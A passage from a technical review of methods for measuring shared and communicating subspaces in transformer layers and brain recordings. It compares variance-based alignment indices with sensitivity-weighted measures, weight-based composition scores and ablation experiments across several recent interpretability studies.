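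The random control is easy to beat. Residual vectors in these models have 5,120 coordinates, so 128 uniform random directions hold about 2.5% of the squared length of a typical prompt. The fraction is then about 0.16 for most prompts, which leaves little variation that could predict anything. A control using components from a separate collection of ordinary prompts would be a harder test of whether the training prompts' own directions matter. Zhang and colleagues analysed each layer separately, so their fractions do not show whether directions persist from one layer to another.

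### Measurements from angles alone

Other recent studies use variance to select the principal components, then give every selected component equal weight.

Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained networks to predict the result of moving a certain distance through an environment. The networks tended to arrange positions along a simple line or curve only when the training moves were long enough relative to the size of the environment. In a version with two environments with separate inputs, long moves led the network to represent both in the same few dimensions.

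Their "alignment" score for such comparisons is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between two sets of leading components. The number of components is the smallest that explains a fixed share of the variance, for example 95%. If each environment takes up one dimension, there is only one angle, and the score describes the relationship completely. With more dimensions, the score can be misleading because a single shared direction is enough for a score of 1. The worked example with angles of 0°, 60° and 90° would score 1, although its mean squared cosine is 0.42.

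The score also has a high chance level, which its definition does not correct for. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space have a mean squared cosine of 0.1, but the cosine of their smallest angle averages about 0.55.

Shai and colleagues used the mean squared cosine to compare variables within one layer. In their main experiment, each token stood for a combination of outputs from five independent hidden processes. The network received only these combined tokens, with no indication that they had parts. Representing every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, whereas representing the five processes separately would take ten, two for each. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the network's 120-dimensional activations.

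Before training, the subspaces for different processes overlapped heavily. Training reduced the overlap, but only for the first two components of each process, the two that the theory predicts. Counted separately, the five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions, but their combined activity needed only 12, so the separation was still not exact.

Their baseline came from randomly initialised networks, so the comparison shows that training separated the processes. A covariance-matched baseline would test whether the planes overlap less than random planes within the trained network's active dimensions. If activity filled 11 dimensions evenly, two random planes would have an overlap of 2/11, or 0.18, so only values below that would suggest active separation.

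The trained networks already separated the five processes in their token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The subspaces could therefore align across layers simply because the residual stream carries the embedding forward. An analyst who compares layers needs to consider this, although Shai and colleagues did not need to for comparisons within a layer.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the measurement closest to the procedure above in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1 70B several examples of descriptions paired with words, followed by a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to produce the right word. The descriptions came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects. At each layer, they took the vectors at the final token and kept enough components for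 95% of the variance. They then computed the mean squared cosine between every pair of layers.

Overlap between layers was low until about layers 36 to 40 and consistently high after that. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model builds a shared subspace by its middle layers and then works mostly within it.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the number of components needed for 95% of the variance also rose sharply in the middle layers, and more components produce more overlap by chance. In a model with 8,192 coordinates, the uniform baseline would rise from 0.02 to 0.12 if k went from 200 to 1,000, and a covariance-matched baseline could rise much further. Carry-over would also add to the overlap. The researchers used random subspaces as controls when they altered the model's activity, but they report the overlap between layers as raw values.

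Equal weights are a particular problem when there are hundreds of components, because the mean squared cosine would hardly change if a later layer lost the largest component and kept the rest.

### Changed directions and preserved relations

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the objects keep the same arrangement while the directions change. They looked for one common arrangement G, with a row for each object, and a separate projection W for each layer, such that

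XW ≈ G at every layer

where X holds that layer's centred activation vectors. The fit was close to perfect from the middle layers onwards, while the projections changed gradually with depth and were most similar between neighbouring layers. The objects therefore kept much the same relations to one another in slowly changing directions.

With 8,192 coordinates, an unrestricted projection could reproduce almost any arrangement of the 1,854 objects, which makes a near-perfect fit easier to reach. The result therefore depends on how tightly the researchers limited the projection, and they chose its number of dimensions with a permutation test. A map fitted to some objects and tested on others at a later layer would be more convincing.

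Oskin avoids the problem by fitting the map without using the concepts. The experiment used transformers with 12 layers, 768 coordinates and 125 million parameters. For each step from one layer to the next, Oskin fitted a single rotation to roughly 250,000 token vectors, then applied it to the concepts' positions. This predicted their positions in the next layer with an R² of 0.93.

The right baseline for this figure is a prediction of no change between layers, which had an R² of 0.76 because neighbouring layers are very similar. The rotation removed about 70% of the error left by that baseline. It kept 98–99% of the agreement on inputs that shared nothing with the ones used to fit it.

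The rotation was about 29° per layer, which is small between neighbouring layers but could add up quickly. If each layer turned the concepts in a direction unrelated to the previous turns, the average cosine between a concept's original and current direction would be 0.87 after one layer and about 0.45 after six. The alignment index for a concept with a few dimensions would then fall to roughly 0.2 over six layers, even though every distance between its values stayed the same. This would be a version of the "orthogonal but linked" structure in motor cortex, with the directions changing gradually instead of all at once.

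The rotation describes only part of what the layers do. When Oskin fitted rotations to the token vectors themselves, the rotations explained 33% of the change between layers 1 and 6, and 38% between layers 8 and 11. Most of the change came from new content. Concept positions can rotate almost rigidly from one layer to the next while individual tokens gain much other information.

Oskin also compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Even after matching the directions that the networks use for their final predictions, Oskin found that their concept directions were about 90° apart, no closer than random ones. Repeating the measurement within one network gave a difference of about 20°, which indicates the best agreement to expect. The directions of a concept subspace therefore seem to depend partly on chance during training. An index is still meaningful between layers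 of the same network, but comparing two networks would first require a map to align them, as it would for two animals.

The evidence for a single rotation is limited. All the networks were small, shared the same design and were trained on the same text. Only five of the nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model, and the averages exclude the other four. Oskin leaves open whether the findings hold for larger models. The layers of those models might rotate different concepts by different amounts, in which case no single rotation could map them all.

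## Variance and use: which directions later layers read

The largest fluctuations in V1 were not the best predictors of activity in V2, and the same may be true between layers of a network. The main objection to treating variance as a measure of importance is that a direction with high variance can have no effect on later layers, while one with little variance can determine a language model's next word.

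Suppose a layer's activity varies independently along two axes, with a variance of 9 on axis 1 and 1 on axis 2. The model chooses between two words using a score equal to three times the activity on axis 2. Setting axis 1 to zero would remove 90% of the variance without changing any choice. Setting axis 2 to zero would remove only 10% of the variance, but every input would get the same score.

Comparing this layer with a later one could mislead in two ways. If the large variation stays on axis 1 while the variation that determines the score moves from axis 2 to axis 3, the later layer's top two components still capture 9 of the first layer's 10 units, so the index is 0.9 even though the score depends on a new direction. If the large variation moves to axis 3 instead, and the variation that determines the score stays on axis 2, the index is 0.1 even though the score depends on the same direction.

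### Weighting variance by its effect

Researchers can read a network's derivatives as well as its activity, so they can measure both halves of this problem. Let J hold the derivatives of some chosen output scores with respect to a layer's activity for one input, and let M be the average of JᵀJ over many inputs. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀMu is the average squared effect on the outputs of a small step along u, per unit of squared step. A measure that combines variance with sensitivity is

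combined measure = tr(CM)

where C is the covariance matrix of the activity. In the two-axis example, axis 1 contributes 9 × 0 and axis 2 contributes 1 × 9, so axis 2 accounts for everything. If the outputs are a linear function of the activity, the combined measure is simply their variance. It is then the variance that a communication channel carries, with the network's own derivatives in place of regression weights.

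Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, uses this combination to choose a few directions at a layer, which together form an "algorithmic core". Schiffman then checks the choice with two ablation tests. The core is sufficient if the network still does the task when only the core's activity remains, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when that activity is removed.

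In one experiment, researchers trained 12 single-layer transformers with 64 coordinates each on sequences that moved among four states. At each step the sequence stayed in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moved to the next, so the best possible accuracy was 0.75. The first three core directions accounted for over 99.8% of the combined measure. Removing them reduced accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.27, where chance is 0.25, while removing three random directions had no effect.

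The first three principal components held 89% of the activation variance, which isn't directly comparable with 99.8% because the two are shares of different totals. These components also passed both ablation tests, and their subspace overlapped with the core by more than 0.99. In this task, then, variance identified the right directions but overestimated how many the task needed. Reaching 99.9% of the variance took 43 to 46 principal components, compared with three or four core directions, so an alignment index with k = 10 would have included at least six directions that the task did not need.

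The same experiment shows that similarity measures can mislead when they ignore which directions later layers use. Schiffman also identified the three directions whose activity was most strongly correlated between separately trained networks, but they were neither sufficient nor necessary. Even random three-dimensional subspaces had first and second canonical correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 between networks.

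Principal components did worse in real language models. Schiffman tested subject–verb agreement in six models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. The output was the scores for "are" and "were" minus those for "is" and "was". In each model, a single direction in a late layer controlled the choice between singular and plural verbs. Reflecting activity through this direction in the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Neither the main principal component nor the direction that the final layer uses to score the verbs passed both tests.

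The verb-scoring direction was sufficient but not necessary, perhaps because later layers could use correlated activity in its place. In the earlier two-neuron example, each neuron has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the output equals neuron 1's activity. If an analyst removes activity along the output's direction, which is neuron 1's axis, neuron 2 still predicts 64% of the output's former variance, and a later layer could use it as a substitute. The core is the covariance matrix times the output's direction, and here it is proportional to (1, 0.8). Removing activity along the core leaves only activity that is uncorrelated with the former output.

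The failure of principal components matters less for concept subspaces, because an analyst computes them from averages for each value of a concept. For a two-valued concept such as singular and plural, the only principal component of the centred averages is the difference between them. Schiffman proves that the core equals this difference when the output is the best linear predictor of the two values. In the agreement task, the core and the difference had a cosine of 0.92. Averaging had removed most of the variation unrelated to number, and the model used most of what remained. Principal components are less reliable for a concept with many values. The averages for the months, for example, could still differ most along a direction that no later layer reads.

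### Prediction directions and the main variance axes

A transformer's unembedding matrix scores each token by taking the dot product of the final residual vector with that token's vector. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) calls the highest-scoring token's vector the prediction direction and compares it with the directions along which activity varies most between prompts.

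Across ten instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions), the average angle over all depths was 83.8° for prompts with a one-word answer, 86.7° for open-ended stories and 85.8° for a mixture of languages, code and mathematics. The angles were smaller at the last layer, roughly 73°, 82° and 81° respectively. Guda proposes that most of the variation stays away from the prediction direction so that it doesn't interfere with the choice of token.

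Chance alone can produce angles this large. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for these models, a random direction is about 89° from any single axis and about 87° from a 12-dimensional subspace. The measured angles are no larger than these, and those at the last layer are clearly smaller, so near-perpendicularity is poor evidence that models actively separate the prediction direction from the main variance axes. But before the last layer, those axes typically contain only about 1% of the prediction direction, measured by squared cosine, so an analysis restricted to them would miss nearly all of it.

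The choice between two tokens depends on the difference between their vectors, so one token's vector does not reliably show which directions decide the choice. Suppose the vectors for "yes" and "no" are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Both lie within 6° of axis 1, but activity on axis 1 changes both scores equally, so only activity on axis 2 affects which token scores higher.

The interventions in the same study support using variance as a guide to which directions later layers use. Guda removed the prediction direction, found the highest-variance axes of the remaining activity, and disrupted activity along them while the model generated text. The output changed immediately, often into a different kind of answer. Disrupting the axes with the next-highest variance changed the output several tokens later and usually left the kind of answer intact. The large low-variance remainder was also necessary for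 generating text. Directions perpendicular to the prediction direction can therefore still affect the output, because later layers can convert activity along them into activity that the unembedding matrix uses.

Even in the last layer, activity can affect the output without directly changing the scores of particular tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but write into directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The neurons affect the output through layer normalisation, which divides the residual vector by its spread before the unembedding step.

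Suppose the rest of the vector has a squared length of 100 and an entropy neuron adds activity of 10 along an ignored direction. The squared length doubles to 200, so normalisation shrinks every score by a factor of 1.41. A gap of 4 between the scores of the top two tokens becomes 2.8. The model still predicts the same token but with less confidence, as the odds favouring it over the second fall from about 55:1 to 17:1.

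Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activity, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect. An analyst who measures sensitivity should therefore take derivatives through the normalisation step. Even these derivatives describe sensitivity only near the activity at which they are computed. In the example, a tiny step along the ignored direction has no effect when there is no activity there, but the effect grows as activity builds up.

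### Regressing one layer's output on another

Communication subspaces address the same problem in brain recordings, and the method could also apply to two layers of a transformer. No published study appears to have tried this on a transformer, so the description below adapts the V1–V2 analysis.

The obvious approach would be to predict a later layer's residual vectors from an earlier layer's. It fails because the later vector contains the earlier one. Let X hold the vectors at the early layer, one token per row, and let Δ hold everything that the layers in between add. The later vectors are X + Δ, and the least-squares weights are

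W₀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(X + Δ) = I + W_Δ

where I is the identity matrix and W_Δ holds the weights for predicting the added output alone. The identity matrix describes only what the stream carries forward. If the added output were unrelated to the early layer, W_Δ would be zero and the best low-rank prediction would use the early layer's own principal components. Reduced-rank regression would then simply repeat a principal component analysis.

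The remedy is to predict Δ. Suppose early activity has variances of 9, 1 and 1 on three axes, and the layers in between write twice the axis 2 activity onto axis 3, along with unrelated activity with variance 6.

| Regression target | R² with all dimensions | Axis chosen at rank 1 | Input alignment index |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole later vector | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| added output | 0.40 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, R² would still be 0.52 if the added output had the same total variance but were entirely unrelated to the early layer, so the result does not establish strong communication through the largest direction, even though it looks like it. The axis in the second row is the one the layers use. The input alignment index compares the variance a channel carries with the least and the most it could carry. It falls from its maximum in the first row to its minimum in the second. A randomly oriented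 channel would score 0.33.

To apply this to the months of the year, an analyst could fit the regression on ordinary text and then measure how much of the variance between the monthly averages lies in the subspace that predicts the added output. A large share would suggest that later layers use the differences between months. Text with many topics is best for the fit because regression needs early activity to vary independently in many directions.

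The regression may partly reflect later layers removing activity. If later layers cancel the activity on an axis, W_Δ has a weight of −1 there, and adding the identity matrix gives 0. The layers have to respond to the activity to cancel it, so cancellation still counts as use, but the analyst should check the sign of the weight.

Attention is harder to handle because it lets a layer use the vectors of other tokens. A regression on only the same token's earlier vector would miss that information, so it may need vectors from several positions. Normalisation and other nonlinear steps also make any linear fit approximate. Correlated directions remain a difficulty, as they were for V1 and V2, but in a network the analyst can check the regression against derivatives or weights.

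### Finding channels in the weights

Weight-based methods look for communication without recording any activity. Each attention head reads from the residual stream through one set of matrices and writes its result back through another. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for measuring how well one head's output matches what a later head reads:

composition score = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

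where W is the earlier head's writing matrix, R is the later head's reading matrix and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The earlier head can affect the later one's queries (what a token looks for), keys (what other tokens match against) or values (what they pass on), and each has its own reading matrix.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed the score for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had shown to interact. The results were noisy, and interacting pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

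One likely reason is that a match in one direction is diluted by the other directions. If two heads each use 64 directions equally strongly in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, and one direction matches perfectly while the rest are random, the match raises the squared score only from the chance value of 0.0013 to 0.0015. The score would be 1 if the first head's matching direction were isolated and the second head read only that direction.

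Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 one-dimensional components. In one layer 8 head, one component's score with a later head was five standard deviations above the average for all 64. They found such one- or two-dimensional channels for queries and values but not for keys.

They then tested the channels on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Certain heads stop a later head from copying the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring component of one of these heads usually weakened this effect by 7–14%. Swapping activity in the channels between nearly identical prompts shrank the gap between the two names' scores by 97.5%. The low-dimensional channels therefore carried most of the relevant signal, but swapping their activity changed the answer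 in only 35% of cases.

### A map of every channel

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the composition score to every eligible pair of heads, neurons and input or output matrices in seven models. The squared score has a useful form:

C² = sum over all pairs of directions of pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here C is the score, not a covariance matrix. pₖ is the share of the reader's squared strength on its k-th direction, qₗ is the writer's share on its l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between those two directions. The score resembles an alignment index with weight strengths in place of activity variances. If we rotate one component's directions at random, each squared cosine averages 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. Each component's shares add up to 1, so the score expected by chance is exactly 1/d for every kind of pair.

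Because of the denominator, two heads that use the same 64 directions equally strongly have a squared score of only 1/64, although their subspaces are identical. A high score requires both components to concentrate on the same few directions.

Wang calculates how much the squared score would vary by chance and expresses each result as a number of standard deviations above or below chance. In the earlier example with one matching direction out of 64, the rise from 0.0013 to 0.0015 is about eight standard deviations, so it would be detectable. Randomly initialised networks stayed close to chance, as expected. In trained GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs in the key channel were at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% were at least two below. In the value channel, 25% were above and 65% below.

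So many pairs score far from chance that a significant score does not identify a special connection. Heads may favour some parts of the residual stream, as in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues. Wang therefore compares each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, and limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. This leaves 1,051 of GPT-2's 28,512 possible head connections. The large number of pairs far from chance also fits the earlier difficulty in *Talking Heads*, since a typical random pair in a trained network need not have a low score.

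A clustering method then divided the heads into five groups. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in its input. Holding this group's outputs at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens. For random groups with the same number of heads in each layer, the median loss was 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the map revealed relevant heads that individual tests had missed.

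Wang also used the map to choose two directions in the residual stream that many components share and that carry position more than word identity. The table compares the effect of deleting these two directions with the effect of deleting the top two principal components of activity in a middle layer. "Loss" is the average surprise at the next token of ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Map's plane: copying lost | Rise in loss | Principal components: copying lost | Rise in loss |
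|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

The directions with the highest variance clearly matter, because deleting them usually destroyed copying. But in the GPT-2 models, deleting them also did much more general damage than deleting the map's directions. A rise in loss of 1.6 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 5, and a rise of 7.0 nats divides it by about 1,100. This is good evidence that the map's plane is more specific to copying in GPT-2. In the Pythia models, deleting the map's plane ruined ordinary prediction too, so the evidence for a subspace specific to copying is much weaker there.

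The choice of plane also relied on knowledge beyond geometry, namely that copying depends on position. In Pythia-160m, the two most widely shared directions, chosen without that knowledge, removed only 46% of copying. The Pythia analysis also had to estimate positional directions from recorded activity.

Pythia encodes position with rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens. As a result, no single matrix describes how queries and keys match at every distance. Merullo and colleagues give this as a reason their method cannot score queries and keys in such models. Wang's query and key scores for Pythia therefore need more caution than those for GPT-2.

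A weight-based map covers channels that a researcher's prompts might never activate, and it doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. But it shows only which connections are possible. An alignment index between layers measures real activity for a chosen concept, but doesn't show whether any component responds to it. The two kinds of evidence overlap. In GPT-2 small, when one neuron's output direction closely matched another's input direction, their activity on ordinary text had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

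### Language-model directions that predict the brain

The same contrast between high-variance and predictive directions appears when researchers use language models to predict brain activity. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of people listening to a podcast or watching a film, and functional MRI recordings of people hearing stories. They gave the words to several language models and used each word's activation vector to predict the brain's response.

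They reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions, once by principal component analysis and once by reduced-rank regression. After each reduction, they fitted a new prediction and tested it on held-out data. Reduced-rank regression needed only 1–3% of the dimensions for nearly full performance, an average of 20 dimensions for the podcast. Principal component analysis generally needed hundreds.

Reduced-rank regression is expected to have some advantage over principal components, because only it uses the brain recordings to choose its directions. The strict threshold also widened the gap. The researchers counted the dimensions needed to reach 99% of maximum performance across both well-predicted and poorly predicted recording sites. Even if 20 principal components had reached 95%, the count could still have been in the hundreds if the remaining improvement came slowly. The gap was smaller at looser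 thresholds, but reduced-rank regression needed fewer dimensions at every threshold they tried.

Transfer between people is stronger evidence that the directions are more than a fit to particular recordings. Paris and Finn found the subspace without one participant's data, then fitted only the final prediction to that person, and tens of dimensions were still enough. The subspace transferred less well between data sets, though still better than principal components did. Part of the drop probably came from differences in the words people heard, since the principal components also transferred poorly.

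Good prediction doesn't show that the brain and the model use the same information. The predictive subspace contained more information about the loudness of speech than a principal component subspace of the same size, although the models had received only text. The predictive subspace presumably preserved properties of words that correlate with loudness. The first vectors of an untrained GPT-2 significantly predicted 350 podcast electrodes, compared with 275 for those of the trained model. At the middle layer, the trained model predicted 467 and the untrained model 128.

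The number of dimensions may also be small because of limits in the recordings. Coarse or noisy measurements can hide weaker links, just as overfitting hid some of the dimensions linking V1 and V2. The study shows that the directions predicting these recordings differ from the model's main variance axes, but it does not test which directions the model uses.

### Removing and swapping activity

In an artificial network, a researcher can change activity along one chosen direction, leave everything else as it was and rerun the same input. Brain experiments rarely allow this. Javadzadeh and Hofer, for example, silenced whole visual areas.

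Schiffman used such interventions to test a linear link like the one Elsayed and colleagues found between preparation and movement. The model again completed sentences like the one about Mary and John. One core described activity at the repeated name, and another, in a later layer, described activity at the final token. A linear map fitted to undisturbed activity predicted activity in the second core from activity in the first. When Schiffman swapped activity in the first core between prompts with opposite answers, the map predicted 61–87% of the resulting change in the second. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs predicted almost none of it. The swap tested the link causally, which had not been done in motor cortex.

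It also showed that reading information from a direction is easier than controlling behaviour with it. At the repeated name, activity along a single axis was enough to predict the model's answer. Changing activity along that axis alone did not reliably reverse the answer, but changing both it and the difference between the two names did so in all six models.

Removing a subspace can make it seem less important than it is when the network has a backup. For the same task, Schiffman first extracted a core only at the final token. Flipping its activity reversed the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Removing suitable cores at both positions brought performance close to chance. Across the models, 6 to 51 dimensions were enough to perform the task, but disrupting it completely required removing 16 to 143.

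Swaps can also create effects that don't occur in normal operation, an "interpretability illusion" that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose activity on axis 1 is +2 for one prompt and −2 for another, while activity on axis 2 is always 0. Later layers ignore axis 1 but respond to axis 2. Swapping the prompts' activity along the diagonal between the axes changes the first prompt's state from (2, 0) to (0, −2). This changes the output, even though neither axis normally makes the model respond differently to the two prompts. The combined measure avoids this mistake because axis 1 has no effect and axis 2 has no variance, so both score zero.

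Setting activity to zero removes its average as well as its variation. If a coordinate stays near 100 and varies by 1, the network may fail because it has lost the constant 100. Wang held whole heads at their average output but deleted directions by setting them to zero, so some of the damage in the table could come from the lost averages. Replacing activity with its average would better test whether the variation matters.

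### When variance is the right weight

Variance is the natural weight when the question is where activity differs, regardless of what uses that activity. For example, Elsayed and colleagues asked whether preparation and movement occupy the same dimensions, which can be answered without knowing what every target of motor cortex responds to.

Variance is also a reasonable substitute when we don't know which directions later components read. If they are equally likely to read any direction, the average sensitivity matrix M is a multiple of the identity, so tr(CM) is proportional to the total variance and the core directions are the principal components. This can be a good approximation even for a particular output, as in the four-state task, where the core directions and principal components nearly coincided. It can fail in a larger model, as it did in the agreement task, at least when the analyst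 uses all the variation between prompts.

When a study concerns one behaviour, an analyst could combine the two approaches by multiplying the activation vectors in both data sets by the square root of M before computing the alignment index. In the opening example, suppose the variation that affects the score moves from axis 2 to axis 3, and the score is equally sensitive to both axes. With k = 1, the ordinary index is 1 because both layers vary most along axis 1. The rescaled index is 0 because rescaling removes the variation along axis 1, leaving axis 2 in one layer and axis 3 in the other. If instead the variation that affects the score stays on axis 2 and the large variation moves to axis 3, which has no effect on the score, the rescaled index is 1.

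There is no published record of how well this version works. It requires the same matrix M for both layers and the same rescaling for the baseline and ceiling. The same pair of layers could also have different index values depending on the chosen output, because a direction that determines whether a verb is singular may have no effect on which name the model copies.
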